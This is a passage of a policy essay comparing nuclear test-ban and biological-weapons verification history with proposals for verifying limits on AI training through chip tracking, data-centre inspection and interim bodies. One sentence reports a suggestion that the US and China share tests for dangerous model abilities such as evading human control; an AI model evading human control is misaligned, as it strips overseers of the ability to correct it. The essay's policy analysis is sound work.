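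The expert work led to negotiations within about a year, but they failed. Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired them and later headed the CTBT Commission's secretariat, produced a full draft in 2001. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would endanger national security and confidential business information. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, also give the protection of proprietary information as the reason for an American rejection. Daley also cites disputes over defensive research and export controls.

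Daley also draws on work by political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why the technology made agreement harder. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks it may learn trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The experts of 1992 and 1993 could describe this risk but not decide how much of it a government should accept. Their report led to negotiations, but governments still disagreed on that question, and the disagreement later ended the talks.

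### Research on verifying nuclear disarmament since 2014

In December 2014 the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, launched the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. More than 25 countries have taken part, most of them without nuclear weapons. Participants study how inspectors could confirm that a state has dismantled a warhead without learning its design. One method uses a device that measures the warhead's radiation but shows the inspector only whether the warhead passes or fails.

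After its first two years, the partnership concluded that the task was difficult but could be done with suitable technologies and procedures. Russia and China sent observers to early meetings but did not become regular participants. No negotiations on dismantling warheads have followed.

Critics complain that such research lets nuclear powers appear to work on disarmament while they keep or modernize their arsenals. Delegates made much the same complaint about the test ban in 1982. A nuclear power can cite the partnership when other countries ask what it has done about its disarmament obligations. But it is harder to show that the partnership has prevented any negotiations, since the nuclear powers were not about to negotiate the elimination of their warheads in 2014.

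Two later events suggest that a lack of verification methods is not the main obstacle. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, although the partnership's research was unfinished and the treaty leaves much of the detail of verifying disarmament for later. No nuclear-armed state took part. Russian and American inspectors had long known how to verify New START, the two countries' arms treaty, but Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason for the suspension.

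### The campaign to amend the 1963 treaty

Aaron Tovish, writing in UNIDIR's journal, attributes the start of the test-ban negotiations mainly to political pressure. He managed the campaign at Parliamentarians for Global Action, the network of legislators that used the 1963 treaty's rules to force a conference on a full ban.

The network first took the idea to Alfonso García Robles, a Mexican ambassador and Nobel laureate, who helped bring together five sponsoring countries. The UN General Assembly passed resolutions supporting it in 1985, 1986 and 1987, each stronger than the last, but no government acted on them. The campaigners then wrote at the same time to the president, foreign minister and leading disarmament official of each sponsor. They pointed out that more than 80 of the countries that had voted for the latest resolution belonged to the 1963 treaty and could request a conference.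 After the five formally proposed the amendment, a coalition of non-governmental organizations lobbied other governments to turn their UN votes into formal requests.

The campaigners announced the proposal on Capitol Hill instead of in Geneva because Congress controlled the money for American tests. As the amendment conference opened, the proposal's supporters in Congress introduced a bill to cut off that money. Congress passed a cut-off some 20 months later.

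The next year the Clinton administration was still debating whether to seek a full ban or a two-country treaty that allowed small explosions. Ali Alatas, the Indonesian foreign minister who had presided over the amendment conference, invited the parties to the 1963 treaty to a meeting in New York in August. The administration planned to boycott the meeting, and members of Congress and campaigners protested. On the morning of the meeting, the United States announced in Geneva that it was ready for multilateral negotiations on a full ban.

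Experts took part in this campaign, but they were working on a proposal that governments had to answer. VERTIC, a research group in London, brought together British and American seismologists to recommend verification rules for the amendment. Tovish thinks their ideas helped prepare the way for the present monitoring system.

Tovish had an interest in crediting the campaign, and other causes contributed. Gallagher stresses the end of the Cold War and the nuclear powers' need to secure the extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. President Clinton had said in July 1993, before Alatas's meeting, that the United States would seek a full ban. The campaign probably influenced the timing and form of the negotiations more than whether they took place.

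The history of seismology still supports Tovish on the main point. Richards and Zavales reckon that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963. If technical doubt had been the main obstacle, serious negotiations should have succeeded around 1970. Governments completed a treaty only after the Cold War had ended, Congress had stopped American testing and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had come up for renewal.

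### When did expert work lead to negotiations?

The table compares how soon negotiations followed the five cases of expert work.

| Expert work | American position on a wider agreement | Negotiations on that agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Under pressure to negotiate a test ban | Began after ten weeks, led to a partial ban |
| Group of Scientific Experts, from 1976 | In favour of talks until 1980, then opposed until 1993 | 1977–1980 without a treaty, 1994–1996 with one |
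| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Opposed to a full test ban | Began after more than five years |
| Biological weapons experts, 1992–1993 | Doubtful about verification | Authorized after one year, failed in 2001 |
| Disarmament verification partnership, since 2014 | Not ready to negotiate the elimination of warheads | None by late 2026 |

Expert work led quickly to negotiations when governments had a political reason to act on the results. In 1958 Eisenhower needed to respond to the Soviet halt in nuclear testing. In 1994 members of the Biological Weapons Convention could call a conference by majority vote, so American doubts were not enough to prevent one.

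The technical work came closest to replacing negotiations in 1982 and 1988, when the American government had already rejected a full ban but wanted to be seen working on nuclear testing. In neither case is there good evidence that the government would have negotiated if the experts had not met. More likely, the meetings did harm by making its refusal easier to defend, which reduced the pressure to change it.

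An expert group can also be useful to a later government. The seismologists who met through the 1980s could not make the Reagan administration negotiate, but in 1994 the negotiators had a tested design for the seismic part of the monitoring network. Biological weapons negotiators had a list of measures, but governments had not tried out a comparable system together.

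## Proposals to build AI verification before an AI treaty

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI systems may soon do much of the research behind new AI systems, faster than people can understand or control the results. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow this down deliberately (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They wanted the ability to slow AI development if necessary but, as The Decoder pointed out, did not ask for a pause.

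No treaty limiting the development of advanced AI is open for signature, and governments have not agreed on what one would forbid. A verification body set up now would therefore resemble the seismologists' group of 1976 more than the Commission in Vienna, and it would mainly affect whether and when negotiations begin.

### What inspectors would check

Most proposals begin with large training runs, the weeks or months of computing that produce a new model. A developer would declare each run above a certain size, and inspectors would check the declaration against what the chips had done. One way is to record the data that passes between the chips, then repeat samples of the work on other chips and compare the results. As of 2026, this method is at the pilot stage. The engineering firm Amodo is building a system on a single rack of Nvidia chips, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed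 for the US & China to pace AI development*. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat such methods and publishes both the failures and the successes.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspectors' visits to declared data centres as deployable today, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world. The recordings would provide raw evidence of what the computers had done, but inspectors would need other methods to judge whether that activity was allowed.

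Undeclared data centres are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site in the sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. That is only one study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think a government trying to hide a site might succeed even with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

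New chips are easier to track than existing ones because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a further search would still leave about a million unaccounted for. A trusted server can check where a known chip is by timing its replies, since a fast reply means the chip must be nearby. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this technique as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive.

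A treaty might also regulate the use of finished models, for instance by requiring a model to pass safety tests before a company deploys it. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers record a short code for the data their chips process. The code reveals nothing by itself, but it lets a developer prove later that it has handed over the true data. A neutral data centre that both governments had inspected could then run the tests without showing either side the other's secrets, though governments would still have to build such a centre.

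In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. They thought monitoring devices outside the chips might take only months to develop, while new security features inside chips would take several years to become widespread enough. They expected verification to remain limited for AI weapons.

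Checks that rely on people are closest to ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in chips, taps on network cables, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think the human layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, though nobody knows how much assurance. They think a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

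### Plans that start from a treaty

The most detailed treaty plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. This limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about four times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

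These limits are strict because a small hidden site could carry out a banned run. The table estimates how long 10²⁴ operations would take if each H100 ran at about half its top speed, or 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The power and cooling details come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100 chips at the site | Power | What might give it away | Time for a run of 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | About 2 days |
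| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | About 23 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Very little, since the site fits in a 12-metre container | Nearly 8 months |

Sixteen H100s would take about four years, so the draft's chip limit makes sense. But enforcing it would require finding sites far smaller than the satellite test could detect.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. In the meantime, they suggest, governments could track chips, fund pilot verification projects, set up hotlines between Washington and Beijing, and refrain from building secret data centres. They also sketch a staged path that starts with a joint declaration by the two heads of state and research on verification, then moves to yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries would negotiate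 limits and test the verification methods together only after these steps.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related proposal on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency and give countries 120 days to move their larger groups of chips to declared sites. The draft recommends against smaller first steps that merely keep open the option of a halt, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late. This objection is about time, and the draft does not claim that an early body would make governments less willing to sign a treaty.

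*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) also starts from binding law. It treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents because both combine legal obligations with inspections.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a study from Uppsala University in Sweden, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari consider what kind of inspectors an AI treaty would need. They analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases and used an international organization in 4.9%. In treaties with more members, international organizations supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases. These organizations were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring as states inspecting each other.

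Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organization with a global monitoring network, partly inspired by the one in Vienna, and on-site inspections as a backstop. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. But their figures on past practice suggest that if the first AI agreement is only between the United States and China, the two countries would send their own inspectors and might not need an organization built in advance.

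### Plans that start with the tools

Several research groups argue that early technical work would make an agreement more likely. Harack and colleagues write that verification gives states more political room and that investment now can shape what is possible later. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that effective verification "could be a catalyst for international agreements", although most of the methods it reviews are not yet mature.

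The historical support for this claim is thin. Both works cite the same study, by Toivanen, and Harack and colleagues' example is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. New ways of verifying missiles may well have helped the two governments reach that treaty. But it came at the end of the Cold War, when both had other reasons to agree, and there were many years when better seismology led to no test-ban negotiations.

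Others propose specific starting points. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a verification project at one of the US Energy Department's national laboratories. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that the United States use its export controls as a trial for verification, since it already wants to know where its chips end up. Tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* proposes that Britain lead. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues call for research that both countries can trust.

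In the War on the Rocks article on the 1963 test-ban talks, Daley recommends joint testing of AI verification methods before governments' treaty positions harden. The testing could begin with separate national exercises or unofficial ones, and it should run in short cycles because there isn't time to spend two decades on it, as the seismologists did. Laboratories, chipmakers and independent scientists would learn what each method can detect, how quickly, and what secrets it would expose. Daley does not expect testing alone to produce an agreement: "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists."

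### What exists without a treaty

Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of government AI safety institutes in November 2024, and China was not among them. The institutes test models and compare methods, but they depend on companies for access to the models. Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to Tomsmilton, and Anthropic could have refused to provide it.

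The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts in 2025 to assess research on AI, and the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board has published a brief on verification. Neither group carries out inspections. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the board thinks checking how developers train and test their systems could build trust between countries and prepare for later governance.

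Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. On 23 November António Guterres called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI that would include independent checks and disclosure of risks. The UK Prime Minister's Office said Britain would pursue the compact while chairing the G20 in 2027.

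The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have their own channel. Beijing announced a dialogue on AI safety as a formal result of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. AI was also on the agenda for Xi's White House visit that September (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The Carnegie Endowment suggested that the two governments use the dialogue to share ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as evading human control.

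None of these arrangements gives anyone the right to enter a data centre.

### Would verification create enough trust?

The trust argument applies easily to AI. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that governments may refuse to regulate their own companies unless they can see rivals regulating theirs.

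There is also more doubt about whether AI verification works than there was about the Vienna network, because nobody has yet shown at full scale that a large data centre is following a rule. Any negotiator would have to ask whether it works, and a convincing demonstration would answer that question.

But the main obstacle to an agreement is that the American and Chinese governments do not both want one, not that they doubt it could be verified. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the two governments were not worried enough about superintelligence to stop. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China would reject any deal that left it permanently in second place. Daley argues similarly that whichever country is ahead gains nothing by giving its rival early warning if it expects its lead to become decisive. Better sensors would not change these calculations, but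 they would matter once both governments wanted a deal and feared cheating.

AI verification may also require more intrusion than nuclear monitoring. A seismic station in one country can detect a nuclear test in another without revealing how the bomb works. To check a training run, inspectors may need to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The same data centre may serve military programmes and commercial customers. Even summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its power supply is.

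Daley warns that this can become a loop in which a government that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and opponents at home cite that doubt to demand more access. Better analysis may make the loop worse, because the software that finds cheating also extracts secrets from harmless-looking data. Daley therefore wants researchers to measure how much each method leaks, and to let the inspected side see what inspectors collected. Early work on leaks might build more trust than early work on detection alone.

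### Would early investment build momentum?

In Vienna, outreach worked best with small countries that had no reason to refuse. An AI body could repeat that success without getting much closer to a useful agreement, since most frontier developers are American or Chinese. A few other places matter because they make chips or chipmaking equipment. A hundred more members would add legitimacy, but they couldn't make up for the absence of the United States or China.

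Having few essential countries is also an advantage, because two governments can start an agreement without waiting for the 44 that the test ban's rule requires. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly all other states through incentives and, if necessary, sanctions.

Support for a treaty would therefore have to grow inside the American and Chinese governments. A national verification project would employ experts who want their work used. American officials who check the location of exported chips would learn which methods work. But the export controls exist largely to keep advanced chips from China, so Chinese officials may not welcome a method proven by enforcing them. Joint research avoids this problem, although it is slower to start and needs permission from security agencies on both sides.

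Scher and colleagues describe their staged path as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The path depends on momentum, since nothing in it obliges a government that has begun exchanging information to accept limits later. The members of an AI body could always describe another year of research as progress.

### Would an early body relieve the pressure?

This danger is greater for AI than for nuclear testing, which governments carry out themselves, because private companies own most of the chips an AI agreement would cover and help shape the proposals for controlling them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said its researchers had helped word the July statement. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Altman had also talked with the White House about building tools that would preserve the government's option to slow development.

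A company gives up little by supporting such tools while it continues to build more powerful models. Its support may still be sincere. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) notes that the signatories admit no laboratory can risk slowing down alone, and shared tools are a reasonable answer to that problem. But sincere and cynical companies would sign the same statement, so their signatures do not show which of them would later accept limits.

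A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on the leading laboratories to negotiate a framework for the pace of development that outsiders could verify, and adds that this would not replace action by governments. That disclaimer may not be enough to prevent substitution. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programmes weakened demand for strict rules most when every company in an industry took part, as this framework would require.

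Building verification before a treaty could weaken the considerable public pressure to slow AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. A politician could respond by proposing limits, or by opening a verification institute, which would anger fewer companies.

Britain may be an early example. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. If other countries sign weak principles or none, Britain could end up with neither a domestic AI law nor a strong international agreement. However, the government may have had other reasons to delay the bill, and waiting for an agreement is different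 from setting up a verification body.

The argument that an early body would reduce pressure for a treaty is weaker in one respect. No government is close to accepting a verified limit on AI training, so there are no imminent negotiations for the body to displace. This could change if governments respond to Guterres's call, because a country that disliked binding limits could then offer technical cooperation instead.

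The benefits a body gives its members also matter. The agreement Daley considers would give each side advance warning of the other's large training runs, without capping AI development. If a voluntary body supplied that warning, governments might feel safe enough to do without limits on development. A body that only tested equipment would provide much less of the agreement's benefit.

### Would it become permanent, or obsolete?

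The test ban forbids nuclear explosions, whose physics has not changed since 1996, so a monitoring station built then still measures the right thing. AI verification relies on the amount of computing a developer uses, but the link between computing and capability keeps changing.

Scher and colleagues estimate that improved methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If training a dangerous model requires 10,000 H100s today, it would take about 1,100 after two years and 120 after four. Satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100s, but 120 would fit in a shipping container or two. A monitoring network designed to find today's large sites would be out of date long before it was finished if it took as long to build as the one run from Vienna.

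Training may also stop being the right thing to monitor. Daley notes that some models gain new abilities by using more computation when they answer, without another training run. An AI verification body could therefore become entrenched in a worse way than the Commission has, with staff, equipment and a budget devoted to monitoring something that no longer indicates how dangerous a model is.

A treaty could give its organization the power to keep up with technical progress. In the annotated draft, the agency's director could change the computing limits immediately in an emergency, and the change could last up to 30 days without the council's approval. A body without a treaty could change its research programme just as quickly, but it would have no limits to lower. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, partly to slow the decline in the computing needed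 to train a dangerous model. No interim body could impose such restrictions on its own. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how inspectors could review the code for training on monitored chips, but notes that this would not reach secret data centres.

Staffing is another obstacle. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They also expect AI to change so much every 6 to 24 months that inspection procedures would need constant revision. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports the same concern about speed among critics of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Some researchers therefore prefer several overlapping institutions to one permanent agency.

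### The case for building first

Political will for an agreement can appear faster than the equipment to verify it can be developed. Baker and colleagues think an AI disaster or near miss might prompt cooperation, as the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. If verification takes up to five years to develop, governments that start after the crisis may have to choose between an agreement they can't check and no agreement. Starting earlier would give them better options, as it did for the test-ban negotiators in 1994. If the tools failed, governments would at least know which agreements they could not verify.

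Waiting also makes verification harder, because factories keep producing chips and inspectors may later have to find every chip that left without a record. Governments can start keeping these records for their own reasons, without first agreeing on what a treaty should forbid.

The International Atomic Energy Agency is an encouraging precedent. It opened in 1957, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, could give inspection work to an existing agency. The annotated draft points out that AI has no such agency, so a treaty would have to create one. The precedent has limits, since governments founded the agency by a treaty of its own rather than as a voluntary research group. Still, having the agency first did not prevent the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

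### The case for commitments first

Engineers cannot design a complete verification system until governments say what it must prove. Amodo, which has a commercial interest in early building, writes that it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims matter most, because some tools can verify only one kind of claim. For example, a system that confirms how much computing power a company used to train a model may not show whether the finished model is safe. Baker and colleagues also treat the choice of rules as a problem that verification does not solve.

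A body without commitments would also have trouble testing the hardest part of its job, which is finding out whether a government would reveal a secret data centre. Willing companies can lend it racks of chips, but that would not show how a government would behave. And if the experts found ways to detect 95% of violations, no one would have agreed whether that was enough. The American government exploited the same lack of an agreed standard in the 1982 talks on test-ban verification.

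These objections are stronger against a new international institution than against research. A pilot project costs little, and its sponsors can close it when it stops being useful. Governments can point to an institution with members, staff and a headquarters when others ask them to agree to limits. By the time they agree to any, the institution may be monitoring the wrong technology.

A first commitment could be much smaller than a ban. Daley's example and the second stage of the path sketched by Scher and colleagues both include advance notice of large training runs. That would give inspectors a specific claim to check. It would also show whether the US and Chinese governments want even a warning from each other, which engineering work cannot establish.

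## Rules that tie an interim body to a treaty

The founders of a new body can write terms that make it harder for governments to accept monitoring in place of a binding treaty. The Commission's founders wrote very few such terms. Its mandate has no end date, and its members keep their votes and data whether or not they ratify. Such terms would not have made India or the US Senate want a test ban, but they might sway an undecided government. They are also easier to agree on before any government has benefits to lose.

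### Entry into force without a single-state veto

Koplow surveys rules that other treaties have used instead of letting any state on a list block entry into force. The table applies several of these rules, and two proposals from the 1996 talks, to the test ban's actual ratifications.

| Rule | Where governments used or proposed it | Would the test ban have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any 65 states | Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, by July 2001 |
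| The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | Non-Proliferation Treaty | No, because the United States has not ratified |
| 40 states, including several from a defined group | 1994 seabed mining agreement | Yes if it required three of the five nuclear powers, no if it required four |
| Every eligible state, but each may waive this for itself | Treaty of Tlatelolco | Yes, for states that used the waiver |
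| Every listed state, but a conference may waive the rest once the five nuclear powers have ratified | American proposal in the test-ban talks | No, because the United States and China have not ratified |
| Every listed state, or 75 ratifications after five years | Proposal by the chair of the talks, June 1996 | Probably, in March 2002 |

The American waiver would have helped less than its reputation suggests, although Carlson connects the long delay to its absence. The waiver would have applied only after all five nuclear powers had ratified, so it would have removed the vetoes of India, Pakistan and North Korea but not those of the United States and China.

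Jaap Ramaker, who chaired the talks in 1996, came closer to a solution. Under his proposal, Johnson writes, the treaty would take effect automatically five years and 180 days after it opened for signature if 75 states had ratified it by then. Any of those states could first demand a conference, which would decide by a two-thirds majority. A state that had ratified but disliked the result could postpone its own obligations. The test ban had enough ratifications by July 2001, so this rule would probably have brought the treaty into force.

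China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected this formula. Johnson thinks a similar one might have succeeded if Ramaker had put it in his first draft a few weeks earlier. There are signs that some opponents were bluffing. A former American official recalled a Russian memo suggesting that, if the talks failed, the five nuclear powers conclude the treaty among themselves, which would have left India out. China's ambassador called other issues make-or-break but never this one. Still, nobody can be sure that all four would have signed a treaty with an easier rule.

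The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* required some important states to join without giving any one of them a veto. It needed 40 states, including seven from a defined group with interests in seabed mining, and five of those seven had to be developed countries. It entered into force in July 1996, two years after its adoption, without the United States.

A rule that is easy to meet can also bring a treaty into force without the states that matter most. Koplow notes that the test-ban negotiators watched the chemical weapons treaty approach its 65th ratification without the United States or Russia and wanted to avoid the same risk. Under a 65-state rule, the test ban would mostly have bound countries that had already given up nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that took effect with any 40 states could leave out nearly every company that builds the most advanced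 models.

Individual waivers have a different weakness, because a state can ratify the treaty but decline to use the waiver. Brazil and Chile did this with the Treaty of Tlatelolco, so they could say they had ratified it while remaining unbound until 1994.

A treaty can enter into force despite a strict ratification rule. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe required all 22 signatories to ratify, and it was fully in force within two years because all of them wanted it. But naming a reluctant state in such a rule can make it more reluctant. According to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*, India gave the entry-into-force rule as one of its two main reasons for rejecting the test ban, and called the rule unprecedented and contrary to customary law.

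### Benefits reserved for states that ratify

Founders can limit what a state receives before it ratifies. The chemical weapons organization limited posts and votes for states that had not ratified, which probably led Russia and Iran to ratify sooner. Carlson suggests using a benefit from outside the treaty, by having countries that export nuclear technology require their customers to join the test ban. He thinks this would be difficult while the United States and China have not ratified it.

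The annotated AI treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies goes much further, allowing only members to own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. This would give countries a powerful reason to join, but members would have to enforce the rule against those that stayed out, and the draft allows them to seize or destroy chips as a last resort. A voluntary monitoring body could not do anything similar, though governments that export chips could favour its members.

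Founders can also offer benefits for a limited time. When the seabed agreement took effect, governments that had not finished ratifying could remain provisional members of the Seabed Authority until November 1996, and its Council could extend this by up to two years. The United States used the full period, but the Senate still had not acted, so American membership lapsed on 16 November 1998 (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

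The dates when other countries joined suggest that the deadline had some effect. According to United Nations treaty records, Nepal joined on 2 November 1998, and Belgium and Poland on 13 November, three days before the deadline. But Canada waited until 2003 and Switzerland until 2009. All five had at first applied the agreement provisionally, as had the United States, which has never joined. The deadline apparently hurried governments that were already going to ratify, and the Authority continued to operate without the others.

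The main drawback of reserving benefits is that it weakens the trial of the monitoring system. A government that receives no data has little reason to send any, and the holdouts are often the countries that others most want to monitor. Officials who never see the system working also have less chance to lose their doubts about it.

The earlier model of a state's decision shows how this can cancel the gain. The treaty was worth 10, the free benefits were worth 4 and the ratification cost had been reduced to 5, so the state gained 10 − 4 − 5 = 1 by ratifying.

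Suppose the founders now reserve half of the free benefits for states that ratify. If the cost stays at 5, the gain rises to 10 − 2 − 5 = 3. But if a poorer trial leaves more doubts unresolved and the cost rises to 7, the gain is 10 − 2 − 7 = 1, the same as before the benefits were reserved.

This is a reason to share the data but reserve votes, senior posts and the right to request inspections, none of which the trial depends on. However, the test ban already reserves inspections, and that has not brought in any of the nine missing states.

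### Time limits and reviews

A time limit on an interim body forces its members to decide whether they still want a treaty. The civil aviation body closed long before its limit, so it is weak evidence for this effect.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better example, although its time limit applied to the treaty itself rather than to an interim body. Koplow explains that the treaty initially ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. This gave countries without nuclear weapons bargaining power in 1995, which they used partly to obtain a promise of a test-ban treaty. But they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, so they had no later extension to withhold when the test ban failed to enter into force.

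A time limit can close an interim body that is still useful. If its founders had set a ten-year limit, the Commission would have closed on 19 November 2006, six weeks after North Korea's first nuclear test and before the country's next five.

The members could have renewed the body's mandate, so the effect of a time limit would have depended on the voting rule. If renewal required consensus, the United States, China or Iran could have shut the network down, which would have given a holdout another veto. If two-thirds of the members could renew the mandate, they would probably have done so every time, and no holdout would have felt threatened. A time limit also puts no pressure on a state like India, which is not a member and would lose nothing if the body closed.

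Reviews are safer but weaker. The test ban treaty's conferences on entry into force are a kind of review, and since 1999 they have produced declarations and some outreach. Koplow describes a stronger version, in which a treaty starts with a demanding rule for entry into force and a later conference may relax it for the states that agree. The review could then change the entry rule instead of closing the body, and holdouts could not prevent the change.

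The two most detailed AI drafts, the annotated treaty and the agreement by Scher and colleagues, both call for a review every three years, starting when the agreement enters into force. Such reviews can't prompt governments to bring it into force, so an interim body would need reviews that start from its own founding.

### A duty to negotiate by a date

If no treaty text exists yet, founders cannot reserve anything for states that ratify. They first need a commitment to produce a text.

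Commitments without a date have a poor record. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date". It entered into force in 1970, but multilateral negotiations on a full test ban did not begin until 1994. The UN General Assembly (1994) urged governments to accept the seabed agreement "at the earliest possible date", but some took more than a decade.

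A specific date worked better for the test ban. According to Glodblat (2021), the General Assembly called on the negotiators in Geneva to finish the treaty in time for governments to sign it by the start of the Assembly's autumn 1996 session. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September.

The deadline alone was not enough, because the Geneva forum worked by consensus. IPPNW notes that the talks there ended on 9 August without unanimity. Supporters met the deadline by taking the text to the General Assembly, where India could vote against it but not block it. Founders who set a deadline therefore also need a forum where one government cannot block adoption.

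The rush to finish also did lasting damage. About 20 delegations had promised in writing to finish by 28 June 1996, and Johnson lists the approaching deadline among the reasons they accepted the 44-state rule. At a summit in Lyon that week, President Clinton persuaded the British prime minister to instruct his ambassador to be more flexible on the rule, but the instructions arrived too late.

Negotiators reopened the text in August to satisfy China on inspections, so they could also have changed the rule for entry into force. The United States and others feared that changing it would make the whole treaty collapse. A founder could reduce this danger by settling that rule early in the talks, before exhausted delegations have to choose between a bad clause and no treaty.

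### Money and data

The United States could remove roughly $28 million a year, or a fifth, from the Commission's budget by withholding its share. If no member paid more than 10%, any one government could withhold at most about $14 million. Under that cap, the members other than the United States would have to pay an eighth more than they do now. The annotated AI draft similarly uses a version of the UN scale with a minimum and maximum contribution.

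Austria proposed another solution during the test-ban talks. States that chose to apply the treaty early would pay for it through their own arrangements, so a holdout could not block their funding. But these states might not be able to afford a global monitoring network. Governments also resent paying for decisions that others make. The British ambassador offended his German and Japanese colleagues by telling them that their only role was to pay for the treaty, since it was aimed at other countries.

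Founders also have to decide who must send data and who may see it. A rule that only members who send data may receive it would end the advantage that some holdouts have had in Vienna, but it would also give secretive governments a reason to leave.

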